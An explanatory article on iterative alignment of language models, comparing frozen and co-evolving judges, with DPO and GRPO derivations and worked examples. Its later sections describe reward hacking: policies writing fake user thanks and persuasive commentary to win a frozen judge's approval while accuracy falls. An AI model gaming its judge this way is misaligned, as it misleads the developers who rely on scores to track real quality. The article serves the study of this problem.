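# Frozen external judges and co-evolving self-judges in iterative alignment of language models

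## The training loop and the two choices about its judge

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text. It reinforces every token of its data equally, regardless of quality, so the model gains broad knowledge but no particular tendency to give useful answers. Developers therefore train it further, and for several years they usually did so with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to earn a high predicted score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) covers the method's history at length. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and a model now does the comparing in a growing share of this work.

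Iterative alignment repeats the recipe in *rounds*. In each round, the language model in training, the *policy*, writes answers to a batch of prompts, a *judge* scores or ranks them, and the policy trains on the verdicts. The changed policy then answers the next batch. A judge can be a reward model that outputs a number or an ordinary chat model that grades answers on request. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists both among the rewards in current use, along with fixed rules that need no judge, such as a check on the format or the final answer.

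The labels "frozen external" and "co-evolving self" each combine two separate decisions about the judge. One is whether the judge is external or the model being trained, and the other is whether it stays fixed or changes during training.

### A round from prompt to verdict

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple training loop. Each round starts with prompts, which a separate chat model writes by imitating a handful of examples. The policy samples four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the loop averages the scores because they vary between attempts. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt then form a *preference pair*, unless they tie, in which case the prompt is dropped. The first round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Training on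 the pairs produces the next policy, which writes the answers for the next round.

A judge can also compare two answers directly, though its verdict may flip when the answers are shown in the opposite order. In the moral-argument training of *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict counts only when the same argument wins both times. Under this rule, a 4-billion-parameter judge left 33.5% of pairs undecided and a 31-billion-parameter judge left 10.7%, but the two agreed with human raters about equally often on the pairs they decided.

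### From verdicts to a changed policy

A preference pair holds a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without building a reward model first. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the objective that RLHF already used:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

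Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, usually the policy as it stood before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the reward instead gives

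$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where the rescaling constant $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one answer beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities the two models give to the two answers:

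$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose, for illustration, that after some training the preferred answer is about seven times as likely as under the reference (a log-ratio of 2) and the rejected one about a third as likely (a log-ratio of −1). With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, or 0.55. The push on a pair weakens as the gap between its log-ratios widens, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the most weight.

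The other common update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each with the judge, and subtracts the group's average from each score (many versions also divide by the spread). Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely, with a cap on each step and, usually, a separate KL penalty that ties the policy to the reference. A judge that adds a point to every score therefore does no harm, but an error that moves an answer across the average reverses the direction in which training pushes it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue that these reversals are often the cause when a policy's score climbs while its real quality stalls.

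Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for using a reference model. It keeps the policy near the kind of answer that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Training over many rounds raises the further question of whether the reference should change. It can be a fixed base model or the policy from the previous round (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*). A fixed reference penalises the policy's total distance from the base model, while a reference updated every round penalises only the change made in that round.

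### Prompted and intrinsic rewards

A *prompted reward* comes from asking a model in words to grade an answer. The prompt of Yuan and colleagues awards up to five points one at a time, the first for mere relevance and the fifth for an expert answer without padding, and it requests a short justification before the score. Such grades are coarse. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, found that a judge marking from 1 to 10 gave mostly 7s, 8s and 9s, and gave both answers the same mark in 42.78% of pairs, which leaves nothing to train on. They had the judge describe what each answer lacked and computed a score from the similarity between answer and critique, and ties fell to 2.00%. (Fewer ties mean more usable pairs. They don't show that the finer ranking is right.)

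An *intrinsic reward* is the log-probability of an answer under the current policy minus its log-probability under a reference model, so computing it doesn't require asking a model a question about the answer. It is the log-ratio in the DPO derivation without the factor $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues call it the reward that the two models implicitly define, which explains their paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The reward is zero for every answer as long as the policy and reference are identical, so it cannot distinguish between answers until some training has taken place. It also changes with every update to the policy, because the policy is one of its two terms.

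### Why the answers must be fresh

The original form of DPO trains offline on a fixed dataset of preference pairs, which includes nothing the policy writes during training. Over several rounds, these pairs become less useful because they compare answers the policy may no longer write, and correcting a mistake it no longer makes does little good. Iterative methods therefore draw *fresh samples*, answers from the current policy.

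The judge's past accuracy also becomes less informative as training continues. Ono and colleagues explain that as the policy moves away from its starting distribution, a reward model's training data stop being representative of what it has to score. High accuracy on old data is then weak evidence of accuracy on the policy's current answers. A 2022 Anthropic experiment, described in the survey by Wang and colleagues, showed this. The researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the two. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the model used in training scored the policy too highly.

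Fresh samples do not correct a judge's errors, and may make grading harder, since the answers move further from those the judge was tested on. But where an independent measure of quality exists, they allow the judge to be checked on the answers it actually grades. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses an answer key and reports the reward's errors over all 25,600 answers that a small policy wrote in each run. The calibration error (the average gap between the probability of correctness that a judge reports and how often the answers are in fact correct) was 0.074 for the proposed reward and 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. So a judge can stay accurate while the policy changes, at least over a run of that size on questions with definite answers. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers often discover a judge's errors late.

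### Does the judge change, and is it the policy?

The first choice is whether the judge's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, change during the run. A *frozen* judge keeps the same weights throughout, while a *co-evolving* judge's weights change from round to round along with the policy. The second choice is where the judge comes from. An *external* judge is a different model that shares no weights with the policy, and a *self-judge* is the policy itself or a copy of one of its checkpoints, the versions saved during training.

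A self-judge can stay frozen or change during training. Stranges and Yang compared two self-judges that differ only in this respect. In one configuration the frozen reference model wrote the critiques, and in the other the policy wrote them as it trained. They hypothesized that the changing judge would be less stable, because every change in the policy also changes the standard it trains toward.

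Published work also uses the remaining combinations. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies with GRPO against frozen external judges, nearly all at least as large as the policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses off-the-shelf reward models and members of OpenAI's GPT-5 family as frozen external judges for DPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline in which a frozen copy of the starting policy is asked whether each proposed answer is correct, and a yes earns a reward of 1. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, start with a published reward model from a different family than their policies and retrain it every round.

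| Judge | Its weights during the run | Its relation to the policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed model, usually stronger | Frozen | External | Wang: small Qwen2.5 policies, frozen judges |
| A copy of the starting policy | Frozen | Self | The baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* |
| A reward model with new training each round | Co-evolving | External | Chu and colleagues: J-Zero |
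| The policy itself | Co-evolving | Self | Yuan and colleagues |

The two decisions are not fully independent. When the judge is the policy itself, training the policy changes the judge even if no one intends to train a judge, as *Consistency Is Not Validity* notes of its own 4-billion-parameter model. Freezing a self-judge therefore means keeping a second copy. That copy shares the policy's weights only until the first update, so one could argue that it has become external by round two. It still counts as a self-judge because it began with the same knowledge and, presumably, the same blind spots as the model it grades.

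### Two cases that strain the definitions

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small judge of 1.7 billion parameters frozen throughout training, so the judge is frozen and external by the definitions above. But it scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, written by a generator that shares its weights with the policy. Training alternates between the generator and policy roles every 50 steps. The same answer can therefore get different scores early and late in the run, even though the judge's weights never change.

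The definitions still work when applied separately to each part of the path from answer to score. EvoLM's grader is frozen and external, and its criteria are co-evolving and self-written. A single label for the whole judge would hide either that the criteria can drift or that the grader, a small model, can't get better at applying them. Developers do something similar by hand when they edit a judge's instructions. *PromptOps* (2026) automates this editing for fixed judges that no longer agree with human evaluation because the incoming cases have changed. It uses the term "judge drift" for that loss of agreement. Drift in a judge's verdicts on the same cases is a different problem, which arises only when the judge's weights or instructions change.

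In the second awkward case, the judge keeps changing but learns from a frozen teacher. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) trains video models that predict the results of a robot's actions. Its large teacher judge takes about 2.8 seconds per video, which is too slow for the training loop, so a small student that takes about 20 milliseconds supplies the reward. At regular intervals, the teacher scores new videos from the current policy, and the student trains on those scores. Gauthier and colleagues built a text version, where a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model labels the policy's newest answers and a small reward model learns from the labels.

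By these definitions, the student in both systems is a co-evolving external judge. It is updated on the policy's current answers to approximate the teacher, so its *judge ceiling* (the point past which a judge can't tell better answers from worse) is in effect the teacher's and doesn't rise with these updates. Although the student shares no weights with the policy, the policy can still shift its judgments by writing the answers it trains on. Gauthier and colleagues base their theory of how such loops go wrong on this influence.

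### Where the information in the labels comes from

Both cases depend on how the judge knows that one answer is better than another, which neither decision covers. Chu and colleagues raise this problem with their own design, noting that if every signal in the loop starts from a single model, it is unclear what new information about preferences could enter.

The judgments in RoboAlign-R1 originate with a frozen teacher, so for most purposes it belongs with runs that use a fixed judge, whether or not its student's weights change. In the loop of Yuan and colleagues, the policy itself produces the labels after the first round of supervised training, apart from a small seed set of examples written and ranked by humans. A frozen copy of the starting policy has the same knowledge as the policy, except for anything the policy learns later. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) bases its reward partly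 on agreement among the policy's own sampled answers, then raises or lowers it using a frozen judge's score.

EvoLM and J-Zero differ on whether the judge is frozen or co-evolves, but they get their labels in nearly the same way, from how each answer was produced. Li and colleagues treat a later answer from the policy as better than an earlier one, among other constructions, and Chu and colleagues rank an answer built up from solved subtasks above a one-shot attempt. These labels can't inherit the judge's bias because the judge plays no part in making them. However, they assume that how an answer was produced indicates its quality, which can be false. If the policy has started to exploit its judge, its later answers may be worse than its earlier ones, and the labels would then rank them in the wrong order.

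How long a training loop can usefully run without outside labels depends on how much the model already knows about quality. Li and colleagues hold that pretraining gives a language model substantial knowledge of how to judge quality, and that reinforcement learning mostly draws it out. On that view, the loop can run for some time before it exhausts that knowledge. The safer alternative is to keep adding information from outside. Wang and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers did this in 2022 by retraining reward models and policies about once a week on new human feedback from deployed models. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models substantially higher. But this approach brings back the cost of human labels, and avoiding that cost is much of the reason for using a model as judge.

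## Labelling every round with the same external judge

Outside information can come from a separate, usually stronger model instead of from people. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. This saving is the usual reason for choosing a frozen external judge. The policy writes new answers in every round, and the same judge labels all of them using the same instructions.

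### How often the judge sees new answers

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters. In its basic form, the judge does all its labelling before the policy starts reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues gave pairs of existing answers to PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, which wrote out its reasoning about both and then chose "1" or "2". The label was the probability it gave to each choice, averaged over both orders of presentation. A reward model of the same size as the policy (both were PaLM 2 Extra-Small) learned to reproduce these labels, and the policy trained against it. Human raters preferred the policy's summaries of Reddit posts to those of the supervised starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained the same way on human labels. The difference isn't statistically significant. Both policies wrote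 longer summaries than the starting model, and the estimated rates at equal length are 59% and 61%.

The reward model in this design learns from older answers, so it becomes outdated as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF removes the reward model and has the language model score each new answer during training, on a scale from 1 to 10. They average all ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, instead of taking the most likely one. This should produce fewer ties than whole-number grades. They used an Extra-Small judge here to save computation, and raters preferred the trained policy to the starting model 74% of the time. With a reward model trained on labels from a judge of that size, the figure was 68%. On helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint the policy started from, which makes it a frozen self-judge, and raters still preferred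 the trained policy to that checkpoint 66% of the time.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to DPO and shortened each round to a single training step. In each step, an Extra-Small PaLM 2 policy writes two answers to each prompt in a batch of 128, PaLM 2 Large picks the better answer in each pair, and the policy updates immediately. For summaries, the judge's prompt first defines coherence, accuracy and coverage. The DPO reference remains the supervised starting model throughout.

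For comparison, they ran ordinary DPO on a fixed set of human preferences. Its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply around step 3,500, while the online version's kept improving. Human raters then compared the best policy of each kind. The online policy won 63.74% of comparisons on summaries and lost 7.69%, and the rest were ties. It won 58.60% and lost 20.20% on helpfulness, and won 60.26% and lost 3.84% on harmlessness.

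A verdict of "better" or "worse" doesn't record the size of the difference. Direct Advantage Regression (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the judge's scores. Qwen2-72B-Instruct separately rates each answer from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy on a scale from 1 to 10. The method subtracts the average score of the four answers to the same prompt from each answer's score, then trains the policy on every answer with a weight that grows exponentially with the difference. It draws a fresh batch of 512 after every four updates.

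GPT-4-Turbo, acting as evaluator, preferred the trained policy to the reference model on 98.27% of summaries, 92.67% of helpfulness prompts and 85.84% of harmlessness prompts. Offline DPO on human preferences reached 67.17%, 81.34% and 77.91%. The reinforcement-learning methods that learned from scores also needed only a third to a fifth as many labels as the online methods that learned from preferences. The summary figure deserves some suspicion because the evaluator may have rewarded length. Fine-tuning on the best of four answers scored 98.07% with summaries averaging 409 characters, compared with 250 for the trained policy and 160 for offline DPO. He and colleagues didn't check the results with human raters.

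### Fresh answers or a stronger judge

In these comparisons with offline training, the online policies learn both from fresh answers and from a large model's verdicts instead of human ones. Guo and colleagues' test of judge size helps to separate the two effects. On summaries, Gemini Pro preferred online DPO to offline DPO in only 35.8% of comparisons when the online judge was Extra-Small, 46.71% when it was Small, and 82.12% when it was Large. But human raters scored the Extra-Small version nearly the same as offline DPO, 3.41 against 3.46 out of 5. On this task, then, fresh answers with a judge of the policy's own size roughly matched old answers with human labels, and the clear gain came from the stronger judge.

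The weak judge's problem is partly position bias. Lee and colleagues found that when they swapped the two answers, PaLM 2 Extra-Small still chose the same position in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 Large. Extra-Small agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time, and Large 78.0%.

A weak judge can still help a stronger policy, because choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one. Guo and colleagues trained a Small policy on helpfulness, and it beat offline DPO 59.44% of the time with an Extra-Small judge and 89.26% of the time with the Large judge. The Extra-Small result is stronger evidence for freshness than the summary result is, but it doesn't show how much each effect contributes in general.

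### What a fixed judge offers and what it costs

A frozen judge applies the same standard in every round, so the policy can't gain by shifting the standard, and a developer can attribute any change in scores to a change in the answers. But the judge's preferences are also fixed, and the policy learns them quickly. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this by editing the judge's instructions. Instructions to favour short answers cut the policy's average answer length from about 120 tokens to 90, and instructions to favour very short answers cut it to 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 respectively, the latter barely above the starting model's 3.19. This preference was deliberate and visible, but one that nobody wrote into the prompt would presumably pass to the policy just as easily, and Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify it.

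Scores from different rounds also become comparable, at least when the judge gives absolute scores. If the average rises from 6 to 7, the judge rated the later answers higher. Pairwise verdicts are comparable across rounds only when the opponent is fixed, which is why Guo and colleagues tracked win rates against the starting model. All of this assumes that the judge stays frozen, but a developer who rents a judge from a provider controls its instructions, not its weights. Lee and colleagues note that they can't guarantee exact reproducibility of their results, because the PaLM 2 models on Google's cloud service may change.

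The strongest practical argument for a frozen judge is that a developer can audit its errors once and rely on the result, but the audit can miss problems that emerge during training. Guo and colleagues measured their judge beforehand and found that it agreed with human preferences on 69% to 73% of pairs, depending on the task. In their early helpfulness runs, the policy then learned to continue the conversation past its own answer, writing a reply in which the user thanked it. An audit of existing answers was unlikely to find this behaviour, and Guo and colleagues had to add a line to the judge's prompt telling it to count such answers as unhelpful.

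Audit scores may also predict policy quality poorly. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models, each on labels from a different judging prompt. The reward model that matched human preferences less often, 74.2% against 77.9%, produced the better policy. Still, a frozen judge makes repeated audits easier, because its verdicts on old answers stay valid and only new kinds of answer need checking.

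A stronger judge also brings in knowledge, but the developer pays for it on every answer. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples, before the policy's behaviour visibly changed. Showing each pair in both orders brings the total to roughly half a million calls to the judge. Basic RLAIF avoids this expense because its judge labels one dataset and none of the policy's later answers.

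Labelling every round with an external judge becomes less practical when the judge reasons at length. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 grades experiment plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 writes for alignment research, and may spend up to 32,000 tokens on reasoning before it gives a score. The paper uses direct training on those scores only as an upper limit on performance, because it is "not practically tractable" for language model training. In the proposed method, a copy of the smaller model supplies the rewards instead, and the expert's written feedback is used sparingly.

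The policy might also gain the judge's knowledge more directly, through supervised training on the judge's own answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) examined pipelines in which a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 wrote the supervised training data and a stronger one such as GPT-4 was the judge. Almost all of the gain from training on the judge's feedback came from that mismatch, and plain supervised training on GPT-4's own answers did better than the existing pipelines. The size of the gain also varied with the base model, the judge and the method of evaluation. The experiments of Lee, Guo and He and their colleagues don't test this explanation, because none of them includes a policy fine-tuned on the judge's own answers. It could explain a gain only where the judge can write good answers as well as recognise them, so it can't account for an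 Extra-Small judge improving a Small policy, though the gain there was modest.

### What repeated rounds do to the judge's errors

A frozen judge makes the same mistake about the same answer in every round, so its mistakes can add up, depending on whether the reference model changes between rounds.

Call the starting policy $\pi_0$. By the DPO derivation, one ideal round turns it into $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled, with $r$ the judge's score and $\beta$ the penalty strength. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that this solution is unique for any bounded reward. Now suppose that each round takes the latest policy as its reference. The second round multiplies by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, and so does the third. After $T$ rounds,

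$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is exactly what a single round would produce with a penalty of $\beta/T$. For example, six rounds against the same judge, each with a penalty of $\beta$, are equivalent to one round with a penalty of $\beta/6$. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives the same recursion for a model that handles images, with a different reward at each stage. It presents the accumulation as an advantage because every stage begins with a penalty of zero, which is true if the rewards are right.

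If the reference stays at $\pi_0$, every round has the same optimum, $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$, and extra rounds add no optimization pressure. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) therefore treats the choice of reference as a setting that controls how strongly the starting policy restrains the final one. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyses a loop with a fixed reference in which each round refits a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. If the fitted rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of $\exp(2B/\beta)$, however many rounds follow. The extra rounds only improve the estimate of the reward. When a frozen judge supplies the comparisons, the fitted reward therefore matches the judge's ranking more and more closely, including its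 errors.

Suppose that 40% of the policy's answers to a prompt share a flaw, that a perfect judge would score the flawed and sound answers equally, that the actual judge scores the flawed ones 0.5 too high, and that $\beta$ is 1. The odds of a flawed answer start at 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. One round multiplies them by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, which gives odds of 1.10 and a share of 52%. With a fixed reference, the share stays at 52% in later rounds. With a reference reset every round, the multiplier grows to $e^{1.5}$ after three rounds, for a share of 75%, and to $e^{3}$ after six, for a share of 93%, even though the judge's error is still 0.5.

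Direct Advantage Regression falls between these two cases. It charges $\alpha$ for distance from a fixed reference and $\beta$ for distance from the current policy, and He and colleagues derive the optimum of each round:

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}\;\pi_t^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

Each round thus keeps a fraction $\rho=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the pressure already built up and adds more. Starting from the reference and summing over $T$ rounds gives a total exponent of $(r/\alpha)(1-\rho^{T})$. This levels off at $r/\alpha$, the exponent that the fixed reference's share of the penalty would allow on its own. He and colleagues set that share at 10% for their runs with an AI judge, so the limit is ten times the pressure of the first round.

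The table applies all three rules to the example, with a total penalty of 1 in each case.

| Ideal rounds | Reference fixed at the start | 10% of the penalty tied to the start | Reference reset every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 52% | 72% | 75% |
| 6 | 52% | 87% | 93% |
| Limit | 52% | 99% | 100% |

A 10% tie to the starting policy is a weak anchor over a long run. At 40%, the share He and colleagues used in a second experiment with a reward model trained on human preferences, the flawed answers would level off at about 70%. They argue that a single fixed reference is too conservative. In that experiment, their method scored 8.526 (8.572 in the paper's text) on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, against 8.502 for a method with only the fixed reference. The spread across runs was about 0.07 for both, so the scores are little evidence either way.

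Repeated rounds amplify the judge's correct preferences as well as its errors, so an answer that deserved its extra 0.5 would spread just as fast. Repetition also removes the restraint that the penalty provided in the first round, and the policy ends up giving nearly all its probability to whatever the judge scores highest. The frozen judge's error on these answers has the same sign every time, so it adds up to 3 over six rounds. If the error were an independent draw of typical size 0.5 in each round, the total would typically be about 1.2, in either direction.

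In real training, a fixed reference protects less than this arithmetic suggests. No round reaches its exact optimum, so successive rounds add pressure until the policy reaches it, whichever reference they use. With DPO there may be no optimum. If the judge always prefers one answer to another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their log-ratios widens, and the reference slows the policy without giving it a stopping point. Guo and colleagues kept their reference fixed, and their policy kept improving over thousands of steps. The reward models in the 2022 Anthropic experiment diverged, as one would expect if a fixed judge's errors build up.

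Developers still have a reason to update the policy they sample from. Shu and colleagues point out that a model can't learn answers that are missing from a dataset sampled once, and that when the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, finding a solution takes on the order of $1/p$ samples. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, an early round may yield nothing useful, and a policy that has improved a little will find solutions more often. In their scheme the sampling policy and the reference are the same model, so updating one updates the other. The online DPO of Guo and colleagues separates the two by sampling new answers at every step while keeping the reference fixed, so the policy may find rare answers as it improves, without resetting the penalty.

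The linear accumulation depends on $r$ staying the same, which freezing the judge guarantees. When the reward comes from the policy's own probabilities, $r$ changes from round to round, and the same recursion can grow much faster.

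## How a fixed judge stops helping or gets exploited

In the example of the flawed answers, the judge's error stayed at 0.5 in every round. Real errors are less regular because they depend on the answers the judge sees, which change as the policy trains. A frozen judge can stop helping in two ways. It can reach its judge ceiling, where it can no longer tell better answers from worse, or the policy can exploit it. In *judge exploitation*, the policy raises its score by writing answers the judge wrongly accepts, while true quality stays flat or falls.

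Both follow from the way training responds to scores. Call an answer's score $r$ and its true quality $q$, and let $\eta$ be the total pressure so far, so that the policy is $\pi_0\exp(\eta r)$, rescaled. Differentiating the two averages gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathrm{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}(r,q)$$

where the variance and covariance are over the policy's current answers to a prompt. A variance can't be negative, so the average score rises as long as the judge gives different answers different scores. Quality rises only while better answers tend to get higher scores. When the covariance reaches zero, the judge is at its ceiling for that policy and prompt, and when it turns negative, further training makes the answers worse.

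Suppose that 40% of a policy's answers are correct, 40% are obviously wrong and 20% are wrong but plausible, and that each training round adds one unit of optimization pressure. If a fixed judge scores these answers 1, 0 and 1, training removes the obvious errors but then stops improving the policy, because the judge scores the remaining answers equally. If the judge instead scores the plausible errors 1.1, training still removes the obvious errors, but then starts replacing correct answers with plausible wrong ones.

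| Ideal rounds | Score, plausible errors get 1.0 | Accuracy | Score, plausible errors get 1.1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.62 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 65% | 1.01 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 67% | 1.06 | 42% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 67% | 1.08 | 21% |

The two score curves have almost the same shape, rising steeply and then nearly leveling off. Between rounds 3 and 20, the second judge's average score rises by only 0.07, while accuracy falls by 37 points. A developer who sees only the scores would have little reason to worry in either case.

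A ceiling and exploitation look different when quality is measured independently. At a ceiling, quality levels off. Under exploitation, quality falls or stalls while the judge's score holds or climbs, and the judge's verdicts become less accurate. A flat quality curve alone, like the plateau Chu and colleagues report for J-Zero with a frozen judge, could reflect either the judge's limit or the limit of what the policy could learn from any reward. Telling these apart requires a control run with a better reward.

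### Does a weaker judge have to reach a ceiling?

A frozen judge arguably puts a ceiling on how much a policy can learn from it. The judge can rank two answers only if it can detect what makes one better, and it never improves at this. As the policy improves, it makes fewer easy errors, so the differences between its answers become harder to detect. Eventually the judge misses every difference that remains, and the policy can learn nothing more from it.

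There is some evidence that better policies are harder to grade. Before any training, Wang measured how well four small judges separated correct from incorrect solutions to school maths problems, using the AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. All four did worse on answers from a policy that solved 61% of the problems than on answers from one that solved 33%. The AUC of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge fell from 0.740 to 0.677, and that of a 7-billion-parameter one from 0.885 to 0.873. None came close to 0.5, so each judge lost only part of its ability to separate correct from incorrect answers, despite the large improvement in the policy.

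The usual objection is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a judge can be useful on problems well beyond its own ability to solve. It may notice that two steps contradict each other, or substitute a result back into an equation. This is also how Guo and colleagues' Extra-Small judge could improve a larger policy, and Li and colleagues rely on something similar with EvoLM's small frozen judge.

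*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) directly tests training against a frozen judge on competition-style maths. The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the policy was a model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge read each solution without a reference answer and voted eight times on whether it was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and, trained only on the judge's votes, peaked at 72.6%, about six points above the judge. A control run that used the answer key as its reward reached 77.3%.

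This supports the objection, with the qualification that the policy probably had much of the ability already. Kenton and colleagues chose it because it had more latent capability than the judge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, give a reason to think that a judge mostly selects and rarely teaches. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", using graders that ranged from an answer key to weak judges. On new questions, what the grader knew accounted for about one corrected answer per hundred. Their explanation is that a reward can only choose among answers the policy already gives. If so, the judge needs only to recognise the better of the policy's own samples, and part of any ceiling belongs to the policy. (The finding is about recalled facts after 120 training steps, and longer training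 on reasoning may build skills that recall doesn't need.)

Checking can be hard, too. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide based only on the final answer, so a judge that finds a flawed step still has to work out whether the answer is right, which can mean solving the problem again.

The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became a poorer guide to correctness. The policy had learned to surround its solutions with commentary that pushed for acceptance. One form of this commentary appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Exploitation therefore ended the improvement, and it began while the judge was still well within its ability to tell good solutions from bad.

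### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang studied what determines how soon exploitation starts and how far it goes, using twelve "cells", each pairing one small policy with one frozen judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Qwen2.5 judges of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge graded both policies. Three more judges graded only the smaller policy, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded only the larger one.

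Each judge read the problem and the solution, without the reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. It did no written reasoning, and the reward came from the probability it gave to "Yes" over "No". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty. The table gives the results for the 0.5B policy, which began at an accuracy of 0.33 on 200 held-out problems. Depth is the rise in the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers, as a fraction of the largest rise possible. For the Qwen 3B judge, that rate rose from 27% to 86%, a depth of about 0.8.

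| Judge of the 0.5B policy | AUC before training | Share of answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
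| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
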